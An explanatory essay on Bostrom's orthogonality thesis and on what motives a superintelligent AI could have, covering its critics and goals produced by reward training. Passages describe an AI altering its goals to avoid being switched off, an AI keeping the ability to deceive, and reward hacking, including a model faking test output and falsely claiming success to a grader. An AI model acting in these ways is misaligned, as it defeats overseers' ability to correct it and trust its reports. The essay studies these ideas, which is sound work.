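# What motivations a superintelligent AI could have beyond human-like psychology

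## Bostrom's claim that AI motives need not be human

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied threats to humanity's long-term survival. Since the early 2000s he has argued that a machine far more intelligent than any person need not want anything a person would. Much of the later worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) starts from this claim. His original version was fairly modest, but people often quote it as if it were stronger.

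In his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The definition does not specify how the intellect is built, so it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. Bostrom also excluded corporations and the scientific community. They can achieve things that no individual can, but he thought they were too loosely integrated to count as intellects, and noted that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

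A motive is any goal that explains what a system does, and the word implies no feeling. An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals because they help with something else. A person who learns Portuguese only to read Portuguese poets has an instrumental goal (the language) that serves one closer to final (the poems). *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog commentary on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* of the same year, observes that the book never defines "final goal" and glosses it as the goal to which everything else the agent does is tailored. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) points out that most adults have good reason to file a tax return, yet nobody would normally say that they have a "drive" to do it. A machine could likewise pursue instrumental goals without feeling any urge to do so.

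Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something without grounds for expecting them there. Bostrom complains that people constantly do this with superintelligence, usually without noticing.

### Motives and psyches in the 2003 paper

Bostrom's 2003 paper lists ways in which superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies. Two of the entries are that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives and that they may not have humanlike psyches.

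Bostrom gave two examples of motives that differ from human ones. Humans are rarely willing slaves, but he found nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity, or one particular human, with no wish to revolt or free itself. He thought a superintelligence could equally have a single arbitrary goal, such as manufacturing as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change it.

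Bostrom's claim is not in itself pessimistic, as his example of a superintelligent servant with no wish to rebel shows, though people tend to remember his paperclip machine instead. Robots in films often rise against their makers, which seems natural because we assume that anything intelligent would resent servitude as humans do. Without that assumption, we lose a common reason to fear AI, but we also can't take comfort in expecting it to have human decency, which the paperclip machine lacks. Bostrom acknowledges both possibilities with the phrase "for better or worse".

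The claim about psyches concerns how a mind works, not what it aims at. An artificial intellect might easily avoid some human errors and biases but make mistakes that even the most hapless human would not. Its conscious life, if it has one, might also be quite unlike ours. This claim is independent of the one about motives. One can imagine a mind with a wholly unfamiliar design that cares about human welfare, or a faithful software copy of a human brain that somebody has given an obsession with paperclips.

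*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an AI system could be "alien". Its capabilities could exceed ours, its goals could diverge from ours, or it could have ideas we were unlikely to reach ourselves. None of these requires a thought that humans cannot think. The paper adds a stronger possibility, that a language model (a neural network trained to predict text) might use internal distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. The paperclip machine is alien in a rather mild way, since its goal is easy to understand and only the absence of any other goal is strange. The stronger possibility belongs with Bostrom's remarks on psyches, and it remains a hypothesis. The paper argues formally that there are more possible distinctions than finite human descriptions could name, but leaves it to experiment whether trained models use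 any of the unnamed ones.

### The space of possible minds

Nine years later, Bostrom discussed the subject at greater length in *The Superintelligent Will*. The paper opens with a section called "Avoiding anthropomorphism", which asks the reader to imagine a space containing every possible mind, where all human minds form a small, tight cluster. Bostrom argues that the personalities of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different only because we judge the distance on a scale calibrated to human beings. An observer who saw their brains side by side might not be able to tell whose was whose, and a microscope would show the same layered cortex, types of neuron and neurotransmitters.

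This argument has limits. The similarity is anatomical, and Bostrom concedes in a footnote that differences which look small can greatly affect how a brain functions. The picture also includes no way to measure the distance between minds. It does give a reason not to treat the range of human personalities as the range of all personalities, but it doesn't show where in the space the machines that people actually build will fall. They might fall quite near the human cluster, since humans will build them. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* notes in a parenthesis that the warning against anthropomorphism holds except for the fact that humans will program the machine's motivations.

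Bostrom separates anthropomorphism about a system's capabilities from anthropomorphism about its motives. Someone who says a vending machine is taking a long time to think about the hot chocolate is humanising its capabilities. Bostrom thinks this habit leads people to underrate how much computation goes into things they find effortless, such as seeing and moving, and to overrate very simple programs like ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that produced its replies by rudimentary processing of whatever the user typed. Someone who complains that the car didn't want to start is humanising its motives. Nobody is fooled about the car, but Bostrom worries that the same habit does fool people when the system really is intelligent, because the attribution then sounds reasonable.

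His next illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on AI risk. Covers of pulp science fiction magazines used to show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky thinks the artist never asked why a giant insect, with an entirely separate evolutionary history, would find a human woman attractive. The artist treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, like her height, that any creature with eyes would respond to, when in fact it depends on the mind that is looking. Anyone who reasons that a superintelligence would naturally want freedom, knowledge or admiration can make the same mistake, because these things seem desirable in themselves to a creature built to desire them.

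Bostrom claims that an AI could be much less human-like in its motives than an alien. He assumes that an intelligent alien would be a biological creature that evolved, which gives real grounds for guessing what it cares about. It would not be surprising if it cared about food, temperature, injury, disease, predators or its young. If it belonged to a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake, "not even to the slightest degree".

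*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Francis Heylighen, 2026) explains how evolution gives organisms their motives. Organisms must maintain themselves or die, and natural selection removes those that choose badly. The survivors have internal preferences that substitute for selection. For example, an animal that dislikes bitterness spits out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. Language models have no such history, and Heylighen infers that they have no drive of their own to survive or to compete for resources. He and Bostrom agree on this point. But Heylighen also holds that these models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because they learn from text that humans wrote. If so, an AI could acquire humanlike preferences without evolving, and its lack of evolutionary ancestors does not show that it will lack them. Bostrom's claim is compatible with this, since he said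 only that an artificial mind *need not* have such preferences. Heylighen also concludes that the models have no autonomous goals at all, but the evolutionary argument is not enough to support this, because training could in principle instil goals that neither evolution nor any user put there.

Having loosened the reader's expectations, Bostrom names three goals that an AI might have as its sole fundamental aim: counting the grains of sand on Boracay, a small island in the Philippines; calculating the decimals of pi for ever; and maximising the number of paperclips in its future lightcone, which is the whole region of space and time that it could ever affect. The goals are deliberately pointless. According to CSER's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article carried by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Bostrom devised the paperclip machine to expose flaws in how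 people picture superintelligence. They imagine an especially clever mathematician, or a hostile organisation that programs its software to conquer the world, when the danger need not involve an evil motive anywhere. (Some critics have since read the paperclip machine as a portrait of capital, which is not how Bostrom used it.)

### Possible, easier, likely

Readers who conclude from the paperclip story that superintelligent machines will probably have bizarre goals are accepting three claims: that such goals are possible, that they are easier to build than human values, and that we should expect them. Bostrom supports some of these claims much better than others.

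Bostrom argues only that a superintelligence could have non-human motives. His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A footnote in the 2012 paper explains that the thesis implies most such combinations are *logically* possible, but not that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of humans. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* also draws attention to the words "could be" in his account, and finds the paperclip machine at least logically consistent because we seem able to imagine one. That is not strong evidence that one could be built, but it is enough to answer the view Bostrom is arguing against, that great intelligence must bring benevolence. He concludes in 2012 that we cannot "blithely assume" that a superintelligence would share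 the values people associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity, concern for others or indifference to possessions, which leaves the burden of argument on anyone who claims it would. He allows in the same passage that deliberate effort might produce a machine with exactly those values.

Bostrom offers much less support for the claim about ease, and he states it less confidently each time. Early in the 2012 paper, he writes without qualification that it would be easier to create an AI with simple goals like these than one with humanlike values. In the conclusion, he calls it "probably technically easier". In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, he and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say only that an arbitrary goal might be easier to specify than what humans value (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014).

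The claim has a decent argument behind it, which others have spelled out more fully than Bostrom did. A programmer can define the decimals of pi exactly in a few lines, but human values are hard to define this way. In Heylighen's example, someone choosing a product in a shop may weigh price, safety, reliability, looks, sustainability and much else. Even if the list were cut to 24 criteria, nobody could say what number expresses a product's elegance, or whether safety matters three times as much as sustainability or one and a half times. People are also unaware of most of the values they use. Shortcuts for specifying values tend to go wrong, as in an example of Yudkowsky's that Heylighen retells. An AI meant to maximise human happiness needs a way to measure it and settles on smiling faces, and the easiest way to get more of those is to fill the universe with microscopic smileys.

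This argument compares how hard two goals are to *write down*. If the builder has to write the goal down, the pi goal is much easier. (Paperclips are a less clear case, since somebody must still decide whether a clip too small to hold paper counts.) If the AI gets its goal some other way, the length of the goal's definition may have little to do with how hard the goal is to produce.

Of his claims about AI motives, Bostrom says least about how likely they are to be non-human. He came closest to addressing this in a 2014 interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*. He said he hoped a superintelligence would not be evil, but that most of the final goals an artificial agent might have would lead to the destruction of humanity if the agent were capable enough to achieve them fully. These goals need not be evil in themselves, but they would involve sub-goals incompatible with human survival.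 He called a goal that would truly benefit humanity "exceptional".

Bostrom's claim is about the number of possible goals, and he attaches no probability to it. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but nobody infers that a publisher's next book will be gibberish, because publishers do not pick strings at random. AI developers do not pick goals at random either. Getting from "most possible goals are ruinous" to "the first superintelligence will probably have a ruinous goal" requires a further premise about how machines acquire goals, and in particular how much control their builders have. If that control is poor, the number of ruinous goals does give the conclusion some support, because a process that aims loosely at a small target will mostly miss it. But the conclusion then depends on the builders' poor control, which has to be established separately.

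The 2003 paper suggests that Bostrom did not then think a paperclip machine was the most likely result of building superintelligence. In the paper, a well-meaning team of programmers gives a machine the paperclip goal by accident, through a big mistake in designing its goal system. Bostrom still concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care. He reasoned that somebody would probably build it eventually anyway, and that it could help against other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

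### Three ways of predicting a superintelligence's motives

Bostrom argued that even if almost any goal is possible, we can still say something in advance about what a superintelligence would do. He gave "at least three" ways to approach the prediction.

Bostrom called one way of predicting an AI's motives design competence. It depends on the designers being able to engineer the machine's goal system so that it stably pursues the goal they chose. If they can, we can predict that the machine will pursue that goal. We may also be able to say something about its behaviour before it exists, if we know who is going to build it and what they will want from it.

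A superintelligent AI might also inherit its motives from a human. If engineers scanned a particular brain in fine detail and ran the same structure on a computer, the copy might keep the original person's motives, and might keep some of them even after it was enhanced to superintelligence. Bostrom urged caution about this, because scanning the brain could corrupt the person's values, and so could running and upgrading the copy later.

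The remaining approach does not require knowing the agent's final goal. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and getting resources, help with nearly any final goal, so a capable agent will probably have convergent instrumental reasons to pursue them. This approach is more useful for more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to see what would serve their goals. However, it does not show which actions the agent will take, and a superintelligence might well pursue a familiar aim by means that no human would think of.

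None of these quite describes how companies make today's most capable systems. Quillette (2024) noted that the key paper behind ChatGPT and similar models came out in 2017, three years after Bostrom's book and five after his list. The developers of such a model begin with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure repeatedly alters the numbers until the network is good at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of mostly human writing. Further training uses a score called the reward to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others. The developers choose the text and the scoring, but nobody writes a final goal into the machine, as the programmers of 2003 were supposed to do. Any motives the system ends up with are a by-product of this training, and its developers have to find out what they are afterwards, mainly by watching what it does and studying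 its internal workings.

Training has something in common with each of Bostrom's approaches. As in design competence, developers have intentions for the model, but Bostrom asks the reader to suppose that the finished system shares them, and with training that is an open question. The model also inherits from humans, though from the writing of millions of people rather than from one person's brain. This could well make a trained system more humanlike than the 2012 paper would lead one to expect. Pierucci and colleagues report a proposal by Marks, Lindsey and Olah that a model first learns to simulate many humanlike characters, and that later training settles it into one of them, an assistant whose goals can be discussed in roughly psychological terms. But a character in a text is a looser template than a scanned brain, and the proposal leaves room for a rival view that the underlying network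 has agency of its own and is only playing the assistant.

The argument from convergent instrumental reasons seems least affected, because it never depended on where the final goal came from. It does assume that the system has a final goal stable enough to plan around. Bostrom stipulates such a goal for his paperclip machine, but someone would have to show that a trained system has one.

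## Whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence

Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence need not have human motives rests on his orthogonality thesis. He pictures intelligence and motivation as the orthogonal, or perpendicular, axes of a graph, and claims that nearly every point on it represents an agent that could logically exist.

Whether this is plausible depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out which actions would bring about a given result. Having these skills does not determine which result to pursue. For example, a route planner can find the quickest way to a bank whether the driver intends to deposit money or rob it. If "intelligence" also included good judgement about what is worth doing, the thesis would be false by definition. Some philosophers prefer these "thick" definitions, but Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality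 Thesis*, replies that the choice of definition does not affect what a machine can do. A paperclip maximiser that can enclose a star in solar collectors could still do so if we declined to call it intelligent.

Bostrom admits some exceptions, so he claims only that "more or less" any combination of intelligence and goal is possible. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold a very complex goal. An agent can be said to have a goal only if the goal is connected to how it makes decisions, and that connection may require processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

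*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a blog post, points out that Bostrom called these constraints "weak" in 2012 but dropped the word from his 2014 book. The post argues that the exceptions, strictly speaking, defeat the thesis, because a vast number of possible goals are too complex for a vast number of possible minds. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute, agrees that the thesis is false if taken literally. His paper *General Purpose Intelligence* therefore defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. This rules out an agent that wants to be less efficient, or one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is. The narrower version is nearly as strong, since it still allows a superintelligence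 to care only about paperclips.

### Hume, Parfit and the link between belief and motive

Many people suspect that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out what is good and then want to do it. Their argument works against the orthogonality thesis only if three claims are all true: high intelligence brings certain beliefs about what is good, those beliefs motivate whoever holds them, and that motivation governs what the agent does.

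David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, argued that beliefs alone cannot motivate people. On his view, people who believe a bridge is unsafe stay off it only because they also want to avoid falling. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every fact, including any facts about morality, without acquiring any new motives.

Philosophers still dispute Hume's theory, so Bostrom gives three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. Even an agent with unlimited intelligence might lack the particular beliefs that are supposed to motivate it. Or someone might be able to build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, and then a theory about how beliefs produce desires would not apply to it.

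The overriding desire is the most familiar of these, since many people keep doing things they believe are wrong. But it supports a slightly weaker conclusion than Bostrom's. An agent whose desire for paperclips overrides its conscience still has a conscience, and might act on it when no paperclips are at stake. The possibility of an alien system avoids this problem but is much more speculative.

Bostrom also has to address philosophers who think some goals are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit, in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, though when Tuesday arrives he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no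 position on that, because the man could still be superb at prediction and planning and could, for example, book all his dental work for Tuesdays.

This is why the thesis is about intelligence and not rationality. Even if there are objective moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent, a machine could be excellent at means-ends reasoning but lack whatever else full rationality requires. Whether moral reasoning might lead a machine to new goals anyway is a separate question. Yudkowsky points out that the thesis does contradict one moral theory, which holds that anything that understands what is right must want to do it. A defender of that theory could say that the paperclip maximiser does not "truly" understand rightness, even if it can predict everything that humans will ever say about it. But then this understanding would not help the machine predict or plan, and Bostrom could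 accept that a superintelligence might lack it.

### Strong and weak orthogonality

These arguments rebut certain objections, but they don't show that paperclip maximisers are possible. To argue that they are, Yudkowsky asks us to imagine aliens who credibly offer a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how many paperclips a given plan would produce, or searching for a plan that produces a lot of them. We would also still remember to eat. He argues that if we can answer such questions about paperclips for money, there could be a mind that answers them just because it wants paperclips.

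Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong version of this conclusion. The weak version is that, for any given goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong version adds that the agent needs nothing twisted or inefficient inside it, so building it involves no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal. It would be false if, for example, a paperclip maximiser needed a blind spot to stop it noticing that paperclips are pointless, and the blind spot made it less capable than someone making paperclips for the money. Neither version covers impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

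Armstrong supports the weak version of the thesis by spelling out what someone who denies it must believe. They must think there is some goal that no efficient algorithm could pursue, that no training or evolution could instil, and that a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve if it tried. The claim about human society seems especially hard to believe, given the range of things people have organised themselves to do. However, such a society would presumably pursue the goal for the sake of something else, such as money, so its success would show only that people can pursue the goal competently. We still have to assume that a mind could want the same thing for its own sake. That seems a small step, but Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for machines we could build.

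He also notes that real developers will aim at a narrow range of goals, so he thinks the thesis is useful to them mainly as a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that advocates often defend the claim that unfriendly AI is possible and then proceed as if they had shown it is likely.

### An AI that rewrites its own goal

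*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses "strong" and "weak" differently. In its strong version, more or less any goal is compatible with more or less any level of intelligence in *every* environment. In its weak version, each combination is possible in *some* environment. The paper gives a counterexample only to the strong version.

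They describe an AI's final goal with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and describe the AI as seeking higher numbers. In their example, an AI of less than human intelligence has a utility function that depends only on the number of paperclips. It makes itself smarter to produce more of them, and after reaching human level it realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but the programmers would know that it would have no reason to keep the promise once it no longer feared being turned off. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. This is the right decision *by its original standard*, because an AI that half cares about paperclips will make more of them than one that has been switched off. After the change, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips,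 even when it later becomes powerful enough to do so.

The reasoning comes from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the paper's simplest game, Alice can be nice or mean to the AI, which promises to reward her for being nice. Suppose her niceness gains the AI ten paperclips and the reward uses up three. Once Alice has been nice, rewarding her would only lose the AI three paperclips, so it won't do it. Alice foresees this and is mean, and the AI gets nothing. If the AI visibly changes itself so that breaking a promise would bother it more than losing three paperclips, Alice can trust it, and the AI gains seven paperclips overall.

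An AI has this kind of reason to change its goal only if it expects the change to advance its current goal, cares how other agents will treat it, and has a utility function that they can at least partly observe. A smarter AI would understand game theory better and so might make different changes. Its final goal would then depend partly on its intelligence, contrary to the strong version. Miller and colleagues think the effect would be greatest where many equally advanced AIs compete for scarce resources and the slightest disadvantage is fatal. Each would have to give up nearly all of its original goal to influence the others, and the survivors might end up wanting almost the same thing.

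That would not necessarily be something nice. In another of the paper's games, the AI must defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if they are unsure, they will only raid the surrounding fields. An AI that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and it loses the castle half the time. If the AI is known to lie, attackers can't trust its announcements, so they raid the fields every time but never destroy the castle, which might well be better for the AI. An intelligent AI could therefore have good reason to preserve its ability to deceive.

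The argument seems to refute the strong version as the paper defines it, if the AI can show others what its goals are. That may be hard, because other agents would know that the AI benefits from faking the change, or from hiding a mechanism that later restores its old goal. The argument also does not affect Armstrong's version, because he claims only that agents with a given goal can exist, not that they will keep it. Miller and colleagues accept that the full thesis applies to an AI far more powerful than anything around it, which is when its goals matter most to everyone else.

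### Taylor's oblique alternative

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects both Yudkowsky's strong version and the contrasting "diagonality thesis", which holds that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks agents' values tend to change as the agents become more intelligent, but don't all converge. She calls this relationship oblique because it is neither orthogonal nor diagonal.

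One of her reasons is that some values require certain mental abilities. Animals that can't do mathematics will not value mathematical elegance as mathematicians do. Another is that an agent has to express its goals in terms of what it thinks exists, and it may revise that view as it becomes more intelligent. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then works out that there is no heaven. It has to abandon the goal or reinterpret it, and the goal itself doesn't specify how. Taylor suspects that paperclips pose a milder version of this problem, since they are a natural thing to care about at around human intelligence but an odd category for a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics.

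She also doubts that we can cleanly separate an agent's values from its beliefs, and gives a short proof that different combinations of the two can produce identical behaviour. For example, suppose that Ann thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. She values having an umbrella at 8 if it rains and 4 if it doesn't, and going without at 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. The umbrella averages 6 and going without averages 5, so she takes the umbrella. Beth thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, but cares half as much about anything that happens in the rain. Her averages are 4 and about 3.3, which have the same ratio, so she also takes the umbrella. Nobody could tell from their choices which of them cares more about what happens in the rain and which thinks rain is more likely. If beliefs change with intelligence, and the line between beliefs and values is partly arbitrary, we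 should hesitate to say that values stay fixed. Taylor thinks that Yudkowsky's aliens illustrate her point, because he makes paperclips desirable by giving us a strange belief (that aliens will pay) rather than a strange value.

These arguments make it less likely that intelligence and goals are independent *in practice*, but they count much less against the weak version. One commenter replied to Taylor that an arbitrarily intelligent agent could still have any coherent goal that it could state in realistic terms, and she herself says that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible. No one knows how oblique the relationship is. Taylor guessed three degrees from diagonal and the commenter guessed sixty, but she admitted that it was unclear what her number measured. *Orthogonality is Expensive*, another forum post, also casts doubt on the strong version, arguing that a system general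 enough to serve any goal equally well needs far more resources than one that specialises. Even if some goals take fewer resources or are more natural than others, that does not mean that AIs would tend towards human kindness.

### The common-sense objection

The AI researcher Stuart Russell has imagined a superintelligent climate control system that is given the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to do it by reducing the human population to zero. Melanie Mitchell (2021), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that such stories seem to assume a machine could be superintelligent without any basic common sense. In her view, a machine intelligent enough to eliminate humanity would surely realise that nobody had asked for that.

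The usual reply is that the system could realise this and still not care. It would have to predict how people would react, because they would try to stop it, but it would treat their wishes as facts to plan around. Similarly, humans know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet we use contraception without feeling that we have misunderstood anything. Common sense would protect us if the system's goal were to do what its designers meant. The orthogonality thesis allows for that goal, but somebody would have to succeed in giving it to the system.

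A critic can respond that Bostrom relies on two different kinds of intelligence, because his thesis is about prediction and planning, but a machine would need the full range of human abilities, including common sense, to take over the world. I think this objection fails because a machine could have those abilities without sharing human goals. Persuading people, for instance, takes an excellent understanding of what they mean and want, but con artists have that understanding without wanting what their victims want.

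Mitchell's deeper argument is that intelligence may be inseparable from the rest of the mind. Research on embodied cognition suggests that human thought depends on the body. The brain structures that control thinking have rich links to those that control sensing and movement, and many abstract concepts seem to build on physical ones. She concludes that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and that it is "not at all clear" that these can be separated. If they can't, Bostrom's two axes are not independent.

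But this evidence comes from human beings, whose intelligence evolved in bodies, so it doesn't show that every intelligence must work the same way. Even if every intelligent system does need emotions and desires, it might not need ours. Armstrong points out that highly intelligent scientists have ranged from humanitarians like Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons unit, though all of them had human brains and bodies. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that anyone who accepts the practical version of the thesis can't regard education and enlightenment as ways to make people morally better. Yet education could improve people who already care somewhat about others without improving a machine that doesn't.

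### What "goal" and "motivation" mean for a machine

Other critics think that Bostrom's vocabulary creates a problem for his argument. Words like "goal" and "motivation" get their meaning mainly from people and other animals. If they mean the same thing when applied to an AI, then human psychology is fair evidence about how the AI will behave. Humans have many goals, reconsider them, and sometimes have a goal without much motivation to pursue it, like a smoker who means to quit. If the words mean something different, Bostrom needs to explain what they mean, and can't simply dismiss comparisons with humans as anthropomorphism.

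As Mitchell recounts, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that programmers would label part of a program "GOAL" or "UNDERSTAND" and then believe their own label. As a test, he suggested calling it something like "G0034" instead and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it had a goal or understood anything.

The orthogonality thesis can be stated without mentioning feelings or anything else specifically human. If a system has a goal when it ranks possible outcomes and chooses the plans that it predicts will lead to the higher-ranked ones, we can still ask whether any ranking could go with any degree of skill at prediction. Armstrong's even simpler definition, which he admits is informal, is that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream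 is among its goals. This definition is probably too broad, since it also covers a marble in a bowl, which reaches the bottom from wherever it starts. The first definition excludes the marble because it requires prediction and planning.

So Bostrom can choose the second option and say what he means, but then he can't also rely on the richer meaning. A system with a G0034 need not have a single overriding aim, keep the same ranking for long, or pursue it with anything like human determination. Anyone who expects these things of an AI needs a separate argument for them.

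### Searle's objection

The Berkeley philosopher John Searle argued that computers have no motives in any sense that should worry us. He made the case in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review of Bostrom's book in The New York Review of Books in October 2014. Searle held that human consciousness exists regardless of what anyone thinks, while computation exists only relative to an observer. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* summarises his example of a machine that is given 2 and 2 and can output 4, though the output means nothing until a person interprets it.

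Searle inferred that a superintelligent computer would literally have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes his argument that a malicious superintelligence is a worry only if its malice is real, and that malice can't be real without consciousness. He therefore thought there was no real danger of computers rising up to kill us "all by themselves". He accepted that people could misuse computers, and found it easy to imagine a conscious programmer making robots that kill every human they recognise.

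That exception shows why the argument does not help much. On Searle's view, the robots have no real desires, but they could still kill people, so a lack of consciousness does not make a machine safe. Searle would also have to show that a machine will do something terrible only if a person intended it to, and nothing about consciousness supports that claim.

Russell explains how it could happen without such an intention, in a reply that MIRI also quotes. He is worried about machines that are very good at making decisions, not about "spooky emergent consciousness". A utility function supplied by the designer determines which decisions count as good. If the outcome depends on *n* variables but the function mentions only *k* of them, a system that optimises the function will often push the others to extreme values, because it loses nothing by doing so. For example, if a delivery company tells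 its system to minimise delivery times and says nothing about pedestrians, the system will accept any amount of danger to them to save a second, even though nobody at the company wanted this and the system has no aim of harming them.

Bostrom's concern would stand even if Searle's theory of mind were correct. According to MIRI, his definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the machine is conscious. He thinks a machine could have intentionality, meaning thoughts that are really about something, but considers this irrelevant to his concern. Whether it does would matter a great deal for deciding if it could suffer or deserve blame. But someone playing chess against a computer can predict that it will protect its queen without deciding whether it really wants to win.

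## Goals produced by training on reward

According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have almost any goal, so the thesis can't be used to predict which goal a real one would have. That depends largely on training. Developers use reward to turn a network that predicts text into one that carries out tasks. If the resulting system has a motive of its own, reward is an obvious possible cause.

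### How reward changes a network

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists human feedback, feedback from another AI model, and automatic checkers as sources of the reward score. Automatic checkers suit mathematics and programming because a program can test the result. Researchers call whatever produces the score the grader.

In group relative policy optimisation, a common training method, the model attempts the same task several times and the training algorithm compares the scores. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a programming task that has a faulty test. Seven are correct programs, but the test rejects them, so they score 0. The eighth skips the task and just prints the output that the test checks for, and it scores 1. The average is 0.125, so the cheating attempt is 0.875 above average and each honest attempt is 0.125 below. The algorithm then slightly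 adjusts the network's parameters to make the cheating attempt more probable and the honest ones less probable. The overall change is proportional to the sum of (*r* − *r̄*)∇log *p* over the attempts, where *r* is an attempt's score, *r̄* is the average score, *p* is the probability that the network gave to the attempt, and ∇log *p* is the direction of change that would raise this probability fastest. After enough such tasks, the model will usually cheat when it meets a faulty test. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted.

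If all eight attempts had scored the same, every difference from the average would be zero and the network would not change, whatever reasoning lay behind each attempt. The algorithm only makes some outputs more likely, and never writes the score, or the aim of getting a high one, into the network. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can therefore reliably earn reward without having any concept of reward. Several different goals might explain the behaviour that reward selects.

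### Different goals with nearly the same score

In a hypothetical example, a company trains a programming assistant on 1,000 tasks, each worth one point. Three versions of the assistant are equally skilled but have different goals. The first wants to solve the user's problem, as the company intends. The second wants to make the tests pass. This is a proxy goal, meaning one that goes along with high reward in training but isn't the intended goal. The third wants a high score from the grader, by any means.

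On 980 of the tasks, the grading is sound and all three versions earn every point. On 15 tasks, the test is wrong and rejects correct programs. The remaining 5 tasks are impossible and have no tests. An AI model grades them by reading only the assistant's final report, and it gives a point if the report claims success.

| Goal | Sound grading (980 tasks) | Wrong test (15 tasks) | Impossible task (5 tasks) | Total |
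|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the user's problem | 980 | 0 | 0 | 980 |
| Make the tests pass | 980 | 15 | 0 | 995 |
| Score highly with the grader | 980 | 15 | 5 | 1,000 |

The best and worst totals differ by only 2%. Now a customer gives the assistant 100 jobs, and in 40 of them the tests are out of date and conflict with what the customer wants. The version with the intended goal satisfies the customer in all 100 jobs, while the version that wants tests to pass does so in 60. The score-seeking version also satisfies the customer in 60 if it believes it will be scored by the tests, but in all 100 if it believes the customer's verdict decides the score. If it believes nobody is scoring it, we can't predict its behavior from its training record.

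Repairing the 20 badly graded tasks would help, because the grading errors make training favour the other goals over the intended one. It would perhaps help less than hoped, though, because all three versions would then score 1,000. The goal the network acquires would have to depend on something other than the score, such as which goal is easiest to learn.

### The candidates in the AI 2027 forecast

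*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) lists the goals that training might produce. It concerns Agent-3, an AI system in the fictional superintelligence scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote. Agent-3 can do all the work of a human research engineer.

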